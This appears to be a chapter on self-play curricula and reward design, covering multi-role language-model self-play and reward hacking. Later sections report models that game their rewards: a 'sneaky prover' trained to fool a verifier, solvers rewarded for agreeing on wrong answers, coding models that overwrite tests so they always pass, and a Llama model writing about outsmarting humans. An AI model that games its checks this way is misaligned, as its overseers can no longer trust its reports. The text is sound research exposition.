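OpenAI faced the reverse problem when it added actions to an agent that already played well. A script had controlled buyback, which lets a dead Dota hero pay gold to revive immediately. When OpenAI let the policy control buyback instead, the policy at first used it worse than the script had. The agents then adapted their whole strategy to games in which teammates and enemies wasted their buybacks, and their skill fell.

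Berner and colleagues let the policy control a new action in 0% of training games at first and gradually raised the share to 100%. If 5% of games include the new action, the agent can learn to use it while the other 95% still reward the strategy it already has. When the agent's rating dropped during the change, the team went back and raised the share more slowly.

OpenAI also added items and rules in stages, though not as a planned curriculum. Berner and colleagues say they were following the normal engineering practice of starting with a simple system. They discovered that the order still mattered through an item called Divine Rapier. Unlike other items, it drops when its owner dies, and players on either team can pick it up.

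OpenAI added an item called the Rapier about five months into training its first Dota 2 agent and noticed no harm. Its second agent, Rerun, had the item available from the start. As Rerun's heroes began to use the Rapier, both their reward and their rating fell. When OpenAI repeated the experiment with the Rapier banned, the rating kept rising.

Berner and colleagues suspect that team spirit explains the difference. The original agents already shared all their rewards when they first encountered the Rapier, while Rerun's heroes still kept most of their own. A valuable item that changed hands could therefore make each Rerun hero's reward much less predictable, which may have prevented the agent from learning how good its position was. This remains a hypothesis because the two agents also differed in other ways. OpenAI could have tested it by adding the Rapier to Rerun at different levels of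 team spirit.

### Curricula that an algorithm designs

Self-play is itself an automatic curriculum, since the opponents improve along with the agent. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, found that agents playing hide-and-seek went through six successive phases of strategy. For example, the hiders learned to build shelters from movable boxes, and the seekers then learned to get over the walls with ramps. The designers supplied the boxes, the ramps and a simple objective, but didn't plan the phases.

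Other methods choose the scenarios automatically. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced PAIRED, in which one network builds mazes for two others to solve. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to train, and the antagonist is there for comparison. The builder's reward is the regret:

$$\text{Regret} = U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{protagonist})$$

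where $U$ is the return in that maze. Suppose both agents score 0.9 in an open room, both score 0 when walls cut off the goal, and in a winding maze the antagonist scores 0.8 and the protagonist 0.2. The regrets are 0, 0 and 0.6, so the builder prefers the winding maze. A builder that simply tried to make the protagonist fail would choose the impossible one, while random placement of walls would rarely produce a winding maze at all.

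In tests on unfamiliar mazes, PAIRED's agents did better than agents trained with either of those alternatives. But regret depends on the antagonist's ability, so a difficult maze that neither agent can solve has zero regret, the same as an impossible one.

In self-play, the right scenario also depends on the opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method that chooses both together. In a laser tag game, it first gave the agent larger mazes. After more skilful opponents joined the pool, it switched to smaller mazes with many walls, where the players met sooner and more often.

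Recent evidence supports structured curricula, though not necessarily automatic ones. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) compares a structured sequence of six environments with random sequences of the same length. The structured sequence led to a 100% success rate with 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 training steps per environment, while random sequences averaged 63% at best. Sorting the random environments by complexity didn't close the gap, so the choice of environments seems to matter as well as their order. The experiment had a single agent and no opponents, so the result may not hold in self-play.

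Automation also tends to move the designer's work elsewhere. The method in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds an efficient route through a graph of tasks, but a person or another program has to supply the graph. Language models can also write curricula, but according to *AURA* (2025), earlier systems of this kind needed many training runs to find a good policy. *cMALC-D* (2025) notes that several automatic methods also need an extra model to assess which tasks the agent is ready for.

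| Curriculum | What the program chooses | What the designer still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Blade & Soul's shared pool | Which saved copy an agent meets | The styles and the share of recent opponents |
| AlphaStar's league | How often an agent meets each past player | The jobs, the mix of games, the rules for starting again and the human data |
| Huang and colleagues' exploiters | Which build order to try next | The set of human build orders and the reward for following them |
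| Bansal and colleagues' schedule | Nothing | The early reward and how fast it fades |
| PAIRED | The layout of each maze | What can vary between mazes and the task reward |

None of the automatic methods selects for style of play. Regret measures how much more an agent could score, regardless of whether it scores in the way the designer intended. A regret-based curriculum for Dota would supply the games in which the agent had the most to gain, even if the best response in those games was to send all five heroes down one lane.

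### Habits that outlast the curriculum

When a curriculum changes, the agent's earlier behaviour doesn't necessarily change with it. The policy-gradient formula gives one reason. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions by giving each a score and converting the scores into probabilities. It chooses the first with probability $\pi$, and that action now brings a return that is higher by $\Delta$. On average, training raises the first action's score at a rate proportional to

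$$\pi(1-\pi)\Delta$$

If the agent still chooses the action half the time, the update towards it is $0.25\Delta$. If an early curriculum has reduced that to one time in a thousand, the update is about $0.001\Delta$, or 250 times smaller. The agent can therefore take a very long time to recover a useful action, even when nothing discourages the action any more. In Dota, agents that had been too weak to fight a monster called Roshan early in training kept avoiding it later.

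Designers often make late changes in behaviour even harder. During Rerun's training, OpenAI cut both the learning rate and the bonus for varied actions tenfold. Such cuts are a normal way to refine a good policy, but they also make it harder for the agent to replace an old habit.

OpenAI Five's style of play is consistent with this. Its early preference for group fights led to quick wins or long losses. The agent later learned to avoid fights when behind, but Berner and colleagues note that it kept many of its early characteristics, including a heavy reliance on group fights. They based this on players' comments, not a measurement, and the reward may have favoured group fights throughout.

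The long training run also plateaued below the level Rerun reached with only about a fifth as much computing power. Habits from older versions of the game may have partly held the long run back. But Rerun also benefited from training settings that OpenAI had worked out during the long run, so comparing the two runs doesn't show how much each factor mattered.

Resetting an agent to its starting point is the surest way to remove a habit, but it also erases any useful skills the agent has learned since. AlphaStar reset each main exploiter whenever a copy of it joined the league, but never reset its main agents. Losing skills is acceptable for an exploiter, which needs to find only one weakness at a time.

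## Assigned roles in self-play between language models

A single language model can fill several roles in self-play, because the designer can assign each role in the prompt. For example, the prompt can tell the model to play first or second in a game, or to write puzzles or solve them. AlphaStar's league instead used a separate network for each role.

In training, the same model takes every turn, reading the instruction for whichever role is acting. A program then scores each role with its own reward, and the learning algorithm updates one set of weights from all sides:

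$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{p}\sum_{t \in T_p} A_p\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t, p)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the role, $T_p$ is the set of turns on which that role acts, $y_t$ is everything the model writes on a turn (usually some reasoning and then a move), and $A_p$ is the role's advantage. The model is a conditioned policy with the role as the request. But the roles often have opposed rewards, so a single game can push the same weights in two directions.

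### A separate baseline for each role

The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, which estimates the reward the player could expect. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, keep a running average for each role $p$ in each game $G$, a method they call role-conditioned advantage estimation:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

Suppose the first player wins 70% of games and loses the rest, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The first player's average reward is 0.4 and the second player's is −0.4. A single baseline averaged over both players would be 0, which is the same as having no baseline.

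| Result | Advantage with one shared baseline | Advantage with a baseline per role |
|---|---|---|
| First player wins | 1 | 0.6 |
| First player loses | −1 | −1.4 |
| Second player wins | 1 | 1.4 |
| Second player loses | −1 | −0.6 |

With the shared baseline, the model gets an average credit of 0.4 for whatever it writes as first player and an average penalty of 0.4 for whatever it writes as second. This would not change the update over infinitely many games, but it adds noise in a limited batch. Separate baselines remove this noise, so the most surprising results have the largest effect on the update.

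In SPIRAL, without a baseline, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within 100 to 200 training steps, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With a baseline for each role, the reasoning stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score rose from 40% to 47%. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noise. In the example above, however, separate baselines reduce the average squared advantage only from 1 to 0.84, or to 0.36 if the first player wins 90% of games. So either SPIRAL's games strongly favoured one role or noise doesn't fully explain the collapse.

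### Games with a winner

SPIRAL gives a model a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, only at the end of the game. A 4-billion-parameter model was trained this way on noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker, and a negotiation game. Its average win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 18.7% to 59.5% over six games, three of which it had never practised.

Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents, which led to smaller gains on reasoning tests than self-play did. One of these models went from never beating Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to beating it 62.5% of the time. They interpret this as the model learning to exploit its opponent. The self-play model won 51–52% of games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier. They take this as a sign of continued learning, but a model that had stopped improving would also win about 50%.

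Self-play can be the worse choice for long training runs. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of training a 4-billion-parameter model on team games with hidden roles. After 40 steps, self-play had raised the win rate from 56.7% to 68.6%. Training one player alongside frozen teammates against a fixed, stronger model did about as well. With longer training, this single-player method was more stable and did better on games the model hadn't practised. This fits the earlier point that self-play loses its guarantee when a game has more than two players, though the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

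### A proposer and a solver

Roles can also divide the work of making a curriculum. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to both write and solve programming puzzles, using no human-made problems. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. Depending on the puzzle, the solver must work out the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write the program from examples.

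The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the share $\bar r$ of attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With eight attempts at a puzzle, the reward is 0.875 if the solver succeeds once and 0.125 if it succeeds seven times. Barely solvable puzzles often go unsolved in all eight attempts, and the reward is then zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the expected reward is $(1-q) - (1-q)^8$. It is highest, at 0.65, when the solver succeeds about 26% of the time.

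Zhao and colleagues standardise the rewards separately for each combination of role and puzzle type, which gives six baselines. Training a 7-billion-parameter coding model this way raised its average score on coding and maths tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-made problems scored 48.6.

But the proposer's reward contributed little to the improvement. In a separate comparison, another 7-billion-parameter model improved from 39.8 to 46.8 when both roles were trained and to 45.4 when only the solver was, so the instruction alone evidently produced a usable proposer. Showing the proposer earlier puzzles and asking for something different mattered more than training it, since the score was 43.8 without those examples.

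### Helpful and misleading provers

An earlier design gave two roles directly opposed goals. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI wanted a model to write maths solutions that people could easily check. When they rewarded the model only for correct answers, accuracy rose but the solutions eventually became unintelligible.

They therefore trained one large model, the prover, to write solutions in two roles. The helpful prover should write correct solutions and the sneaky prover wrong ones, and both have to convince a much smaller model, the verifier, that the solution is correct. The verifier has its own weights and learns from solutions by earlier provers. In the version that worked best, the program shifts the verifier's scores so that the average is 0, then applies this rule:

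| Solution | Helpful prover's reward | Sneaky prover's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a verifier score of 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong, with a verifier score of 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Either, with a score below average | −1 | −1 |

Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people given 45 seconds per solution judged its work faster and more accurately. The helpful prover remained less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers. GPT-4 rated the sneaky prover's mistakes as increasingly subtle. People also found them harder to spot in a pilot study, but Kirchner and colleagues consider that study flawed.

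Another version of the reward gave the prover the verifier's score if its solution was right in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role, and −2 otherwise. The sneaky prover quickly learned to be wrong but was slower to become convincing, and later verifiers weren't consistently harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers had developed different writing styles, so the verifier could recognise the sneaky one without checking the maths. If so, both provers were following their roles, but the verifier had stopped learning to find mistakes.

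### When self-play stalls

A role can also stop developing because every game ends the same way. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found this in three games of free conversation. In Don't Say It, each player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word. In the other two, the players trade resources or split a sum of money.

During training on the trading game, the model's reward and the length of its games rose, while its win rate against a Gemini model fell. Nearly all the training games were ending with the same result. If every game is a draw, the reward and the baseline are both 0, so the advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. The same happens if one role always wins, because its reward and baseline are both 1.

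Wang and colleagues' remedy, called DEPT, still uses one model for both roles but gives each role a fast baseline that follows recent results and a slow one that covers a longer period. When the two agree, results have stopped changing. The method also measures the variety of results by their entropy $H$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and combines the two signals:

$$\lambda = \big(1 - \tanh|b_{\text{fast}} - b_{\text{slow}}|\big)\sqrt{1-H}, \qquad \tilde b = (1-\lambda)\,b_{\text{slow}} + \lambda V$$

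The new baseline is $\tilde b$. $V$ is the highest value the fast baseline has ever reached if a game has the most common result, and the lowest otherwise.

Suppose every game is a draw and the fast baseline has ranged from −0.3 to 0.3. Then $\lambda$ is 1, and a draw has an advantage of 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 instead of 0, which pushes the model away from its current play. A rare win would have an advantage of about 1 + 0.3 = 1.3.

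This baseline depends on how the game ended, so it can change the goal of training, which an ordinary baseline does not. At $\lambda = 1$, it has the same effect as a bonus of 0.6 for any uncommon result, including a loss. That could be harmful in noughts and crosses, where good players should always draw.

The table shows win rates for a 4-billion-parameter model. The harder versions were not used in training.

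| Game | Before training | SPIRAL's method | DEPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't Say It | 3.4% | 45.9% | 56.7% |
| Trading resources | 1.0% | 16.8% | 32.4% |
| Splitting money | 1.6% | 27.7% | 34.1% |
| Harder Don't Say It | 0.4% | 18.0% | 22.9% |
| Harder trading | 0.1% | 12.6% | 15.4% |
| Harder splitting | 3.8% | 24.0% | 30.5% |

With the smaller model, DEPT's lead over SPIRAL's method in the trading game shrinks from 15.5 points to 2.8 in the harder version. Much of what that model learned therefore seems specific to the original game. With an 8-billion-parameter model, DEPT keeps a larger lead in the harder version, winning 17.1% compared with 6.5% for SPIRAL's method.

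Wang and colleagues also compared the meaning of what the players wrote and found more variety with DEPT, which supports their explanation. Identical results alone don't prove that the model has only one tactic, because different tactics can all lead to a draw.

Proposers and solvers can stall in a similar way. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) describes a solver whose answers became so uniform that it solved each problem either every time or never. Under Absolute Zero's rule, the proposer would get no reward in either case. Keeping the solver's answers varied, for example with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, avoids this.

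The right difficulty for the proposer's problems also changes as the solver changes. *DARC* (2026) notes that a change that makes problems suitably difficult for the current solver may be wrong for a later one. In a re-run of R-Zero, an earlier system, difficulty went up and down instead of rising steadily. A designer may not notice such a problem in time, since *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that proposers stagnated early in training and that standard diversity measures failed to detect it.

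### Playing the role or copying its form

A program can score a move only if it can find the move in the model's text, so designers usually reward the right format as well. Absolute Zero gives a penalty of 0.5 for a well-formatted wrong answer and a penalty of 1 for any badly formatted answer, even a correct one. A model can therefore raise its reward considerably by learning the format, before it gets any better at the task.

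SPIRAL's results suggest that part of the gain came from learning the required format. Before training, the model won 17.5% of its games of noughts and crosses against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player that chose moves at random won 24.5%, so the model was probably making illegal moves. An ordinary instruction-tuned model that hadn't trained on the games averaged 57.6% over the six games, close to the self-play model's 59.5%.

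But format can't explain everything. Liu and colleagues also trained a specialist on each game and had the three specialists play one another at Pig Dice, a dice game new to all of them. The poker specialist won 91.7% of these games and the negotiation specialist won 1.1%. All three beat Gemini in at least 97% of games, so the ability to make legal moves can't alone account for the difference between them.

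In conversation games, a player can also appear to play its role by repeating what others say, so *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* counts speeches that nearly copy earlier ones. When a player with a hidden role does this, it is copying an opponent. Copying may help the player stay hidden, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean bad play, but it suggests that the player's own arguments may contribute little to its win rate.

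The model's reasoning can also drift from what was intended, since the reward usually depends only on the answer. Zhao and colleagues found that a Llama model trained with their method occasionally wrote alarming passages, including one about wanting to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They give examples but don't report how often such passages appeared, so it is unclear how much the training contributed.

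### Shared weights and collusion

Sharing weights between roles is meant to let practice in one role improve another. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes a proposer that must write a valid mathematical model and working code for each problem, which are the same skills the solver needs. The solver's practice in turn helps the proposer write valid problems. This is plausible, but testing it directly would require comparing shared weights with separate ones.

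Using one model for every role also works when the roles have a common goal. In *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), one model acts as a planner and as the workers that carry out its plan. Every role receives a reward for the final answer, and each worker also receives credit based on whether the answer would have been worse without its contribution. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 32.6 over four tests of research and question answering, compared with 30.8 for an earlier method that gave every role the same reward and 27.9 for training a single agent.

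Opposed roles may interfere with each other when they share weights. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, perhaps because training the sneaky prover changed the same weights. They also worried that the sneaky prover was finding it harder to fool the verifier because of this interference, rather than because the verifier had improved. But sneaky provers trained with separate weights also generally took longer to fool later verifiers, so interference wasn't the only reason.

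Worse, the roles may earn high rewards together without doing the task. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied a model that writes Python programs and predicts their output. In some runs, each of the solver's 16 attempts earned a reward equal to the share of attempts that gave the same answer, so 12 matching answers would earn 0.75 each, whether or not they were correct. Some runs also had a filter that accepted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice.

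| Solver's reward | Accuracy with the filter | Accuracy without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 71% | 0.2–0.6% |
| Agreement between attempts | 67% | 0.2–0.7% |

Accuracy before training was about 14%. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for agreement earned nearly the full reward within about 200 steps while getting almost every answer wrong. Giving the proposer access to the correct outputs sped this up, apparently because clean, well-structured programs helped the attempts agree.

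The attempts that agree are all the solver's, so this isn't quite collusion between the proposer and the solver. It also required no plan, since copies of the same model can easily reach the same wrong answer. All the runs used shared weights, so they don't show whether separate networks would have avoided the problem.

Solvers rewarded for correct answers collapsed for a different reason. Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output varied from run to run, so the solver had no reliable answer to learn. Pu and colleagues rewarded the proposer most for unsolved puzzles, whereas Absolute Zero gives no reward for those, so their setup may exaggerate the risk of collapse. In a simpler programming language where a program always gives the same output, solvers rewarded for correct answers stayed near their starting accuracy of 53% without the filter, while those rewarded for agreement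 fell to 18% and 38%.

When the filter let through 5% of the bad programs, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy held up until the filter let through a much larger share. Comparing rewards with correct answers during training can therefore reveal a faulty filter before test accuracy falls.

### Transfer outside the game

If a role teaches real reasoning, the model should get better at problems unrelated to the game. Liu and colleagues tested this on eight sets of questions, mostly maths. They compared self-play with training a model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

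| Model | Before training | Imitation of games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play improved every model, by 8 to 10.5 points for the three base models and 1.4 to 2 points for the two already trained to follow instructions or reason. Some of the base models' larger gains may therefore come from learning to reason at length and give a clear final answer, which the other two could already do. But training against a random opponent didn't produce these gains, so practice at writing moves wasn't enough.

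Liu and colleagues argue that specific reasoning habits carry over from games to maths. By GPT-4.1's count, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of late training games and 71% of its maths solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% and 28%, and the lower maths figure is reasonable because few maths problems call for such calculations. These counts show that the same forms of reasoning appear in both places, but not that the games caused the improvement.

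The size of the gain also depends on the games. When Wang and colleagues used SPIRAL's method to train the same two Qwen models on their conversation games, scores on the same eight sets of questions rose by 3.7 and 4.9 points, about half or less of the gains Liu and colleagues report. DEPT increased the gains to 7.6 and 6.8 points.

Absolute Zero offers better evidence of transfer between subjects, because its model practised only on programs. The maths score of its 7-billion-parameter coding model rose from 23.9 to 39.1, while models trained on human-made coding problems gained 0.65 points on average. The improvement again depended on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B's maths score rose only from 3.4 to 6.8.

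## Reward hacking of behaviour terms

The machines in Horizon Forbidden West carry weapons, shields, canisters and other parts that players can shoot off. Sony's agent has 18 styles, three of which reward it for removing these parts. Capobianco and colleagues found that the agent removed about twice as many parts when asked to. But the reward counted a part as removed whether the agent detached it or destroyed it, so the agent used the Skykiller, whose explosive ammunition often takes off several parts at once. The researchers call this strategy crude.

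The adherence score was little help in spotting this, because it measures the fraction of the requested parts that the agent removed. Removals under the three styles were also strongly correlated. This may mean that an agent asked to remove one kind of part tends to remove the others too, as an explosion would.

One fix is to reward the agent only for parts that come off whole. Suppose a machine has six parts and the agent can fight it in three ways.

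| Way of fighting | Parts removed | Parts removed whole |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the parts | 0 | 0 |
| Aimed arrows | 3 | 3 |
| Explosives | 6 | 1 |

The original reward favours explosives by 6 to 3, while the new one favours arrows by 3 to 1. But under the new reward, an agent that shoots off three parts whole and then blows up the rest still scores 3, the same as one that leaves the rest alone. A penalty for each destroyed part would fix this, but parts also break in an ordinary fight, so the agent might become reluctant to finish off the machine. The new reward also counts parts that an explosion knocks off whole, which it shouldn't if the player wanted careful aim.

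### When a measure is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn the idea of reward hacking into a formal test. They call the written reward the proxy and compare it with the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. The proxy is hackable if the agent has two policies available, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

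where $J$ is the expected return. In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the designer wants whole parts, the change from arrows to explosives does exactly that. Without explosives, the other two policies come in the same order on both measures, so the same proxy would be unhackable. A measure can therefore be safe until the agent discovers a new technique.

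A proxy reward can leave out part of the true objective without allowing reward hacking, depending on what it leaves out. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the reward while lowering the true value. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, even though those two together are worth twice as much to the owner.

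That reassurance depends on the robot following a fixed plan. Most of the agents described so far choose actions probabilistically, which gives them far more policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same return, which makes it useless. An example with three policies shows why.

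| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the three correctly. But an agent that tosses a coin before each game to choose between A and C averages 1.5 on both measures, so switching from B to the coin toss raises the proxy from 1 to 1.5 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.5.

The switch works because B is a third of the way from the worst policy to the best on the proxy, but two thirds of the way on the true reward. Any mixture that plays A between a third and two thirds of the time therefore scores higher than B on the proxy and lower on the true reward. To rule this out for every possible policy, both measures would have to place each policy equally far between worst and best, and the proxy would then just be the true reward in other units. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help,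 because the proof covers those too.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is very demanding. A proxy counts as hackable even if training would never produce policies close to the two that violate the standard. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a less strict definition by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

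A designer can check something close to this by comparing the trained agent with the reference, but the result depends on the reference. In the example with machine parts, an agent that uses explosives gets 1 whole part. It does worse than a reference that uses arrows and gets 3, but better than one that ignores the parts and gets 0, even though the player still doesn't get what they wanted.

### Exploits in hide-and-seek

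Self-play is good at finding such gaps because each side keeps looking for anything that beats the other. In the hide-and-seek experiments described earlier, the hiders received 1 at each step when the seekers could see none of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. Baker and colleagues found that seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulation let agents push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding. Hiders learned to force ramps out of the arena by exploiting faults in the simulated physics.

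Riding a box is a legitimate strategy if the designer only wanted the seekers to find the hiders, since they did find them. It is reward hacking if the designer also wanted behaviour that would make sense in the physical world, which the reward did not cover.

The hiders eventually learned to lock the boxes in place before the seekers could use them. Opponents have an incentive to stop an exploit that makes them lose games, but not one that only lets an agent earn a style bonus too easily. A zero-sum correction would subtract the agent's bonus from the opponents' reward, giving them an incentive to stop the exploit, but they would then also try to prevent the intended behaviour.

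Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt studied the problem more systematically in 2022. They wrote proxy rewards by hand for several environments and trained agents on them. Skalse and colleagues report that this led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. Pan and colleagues built the proxies to study this problem, so 5 in 9 is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. In some cases the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, and then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Good early results are therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe to train on for longer.

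### Which outcomes the weights treat as equal

A designer can find some faults in a reward function before training by working out which outcomes it treats as equally good. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail. It applied this check to the nine that gave enough information.

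The first comparison was between a car that crashes halfway to its destination and one that stays parked. Suppose a car earns 1 per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 3 for a crash. Crashing halfway then scores 5 − 3 = 2, while staying parked scores 0. Seven of the nine published rewards also gave the crash a higher score than staying parked.

A larger penalty reverses the order, but it may still accept far too much risk. With a penalty of 10, a crash halfway scores −5 and a successful trip scores 10. If $p$ is the probability of success, driving and staying parked are equally good when

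$$10p - 5(1-p) = 0$$

which gives $p = 1/3$. The reward is thus indifferent between a parked car and one that crashes on two trips out of three, or once every 10 kilometres. In this simple reward, that distance is just the crash penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. A designer who would accept at most one crash in 100,000 kilometres needs a penalty 100,000 times the reward for one kilometre.

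Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver and still satisfy the strictest of the nine rewards. One of the nine came from a racing video game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.

The same question is useful for a behaviour term. At Sony's maximum weight for melee combat, as calculated earlier, the reward for 67 points of spear damage makes up for dying. A designer who finds that exchange absurd can lower the weight before training.

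A realistic crash penalty could teach an agent early in training never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to the realistic value as the agent's driving improves. The final reward then matches what the designer wants, and the smaller penalties are only a training aid.

They also found that at least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded how the car drove as well as the results it achieved. One reward, for example, penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight of the ten papers they studied in detail included such rewards, and none of the eight explicitly separated them from the true rewards.

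### Are these just ordinary mistakes?

Knox and colleagues object to the term "reward hacking" because it blames the agent for correctly maximising a flawed reward. They saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers and think trial and error explains this. A designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward and try again. All eight research teams that described their design process had worked this way. On this view, many reported hacks are ordinary specification errors that testing finds and fixes. Skalse and colleagues also wrote in 2022 that, with some care, designers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice.

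This seems right for faults that anyone would notice by watching the agent. The driving papers show how less obvious faults survive. Trial and error had not corrected the seven rewards that ranked a crash above staying parked, perhaps because researchers rarely test whether a car should drive at all. In the racing game, the car kept to the middle of the track even when that wasn't the best line, because the reward encouraged it to. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the ones they used for testing. If so, the final agent has more time to find faults that didn't show up in testing.

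### Language models that rewrite the test

Programming tasks make it easy to tell honest success from hacking. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model could edit both the file for its solution and the file containing the test. The reward depended mostly on whether the test passed, with a small part for format. The researchers separately checked each answer against the original puzzle but never used that result in training.

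With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then added a step before reinforcement learning, training models on 15,599 example solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every example that passed the test, including about 1.2% in which o4-mini had cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not cheated before, then cheated on 96% of problems, nearly always by replacing the test with one that always passes. Llama-3.1-8B still almost never cheated after the same preparation, so the result depends heavily on the model.

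The habit also spread to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues used another model to judge solutions that passed the visible tests on a standard set of programming problems. The share judged to be hacks rose from 3% before training to 38% after it.

They then tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Remedy | Cheating | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to change the tests | Below 20% | Falls to zero |
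| Milder instruction | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Instruction to cheat, in training only | Below 20% | Falls early, then partly recovers |
| Penalty for cheating | Below 20% | Recovers and keeps improving |
| Removing cheating from the examples | Near zero | About 78% |

Cheating became rare in every case, but some models also stopped solving puzzles. A designer who measured only cheating would miss this and consider the strict instruction a success.

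The penalty $p$ reduced the reward for cheating from 1 to $1-p$, with $p$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. An honest failure received 0. If the model solves a share $q$ of puzzles honestly, honesty gives a higher average reward than cheating only when $q > 1-p$. This threshold is 75% at the smallest penalty and 25% at the largest, which may be why larger penalties worked better.

Every way of cheating in this environment involved changing a file, which a program can detect reliably, so the program could apply the penalty without judging motives. In other settings, penalising only detected violations can teach an agent to conceal them.

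### Inoculation prompting

Instructing the model to cheat during training is called inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, define it as changing the training prompts to include an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour. In the terms used earlier, the instruction is a request to a conditioned policy. The model learns to cheat when asked, and after training it receives ordinary prompts without that request.

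Wichers and colleagues tested this on models that learned by imitating examples. In one experiment, every example was a program written to pass only the test shown in the prompt. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model still did better after training than before. It could learn correct syntax and how to follow instructions even from these hacks.

The wording of the instruction matters a great deal. In a test about flattery, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's answer was right worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way. Instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the instructions drew out any hacking before training, so this measure could not help choose between them.

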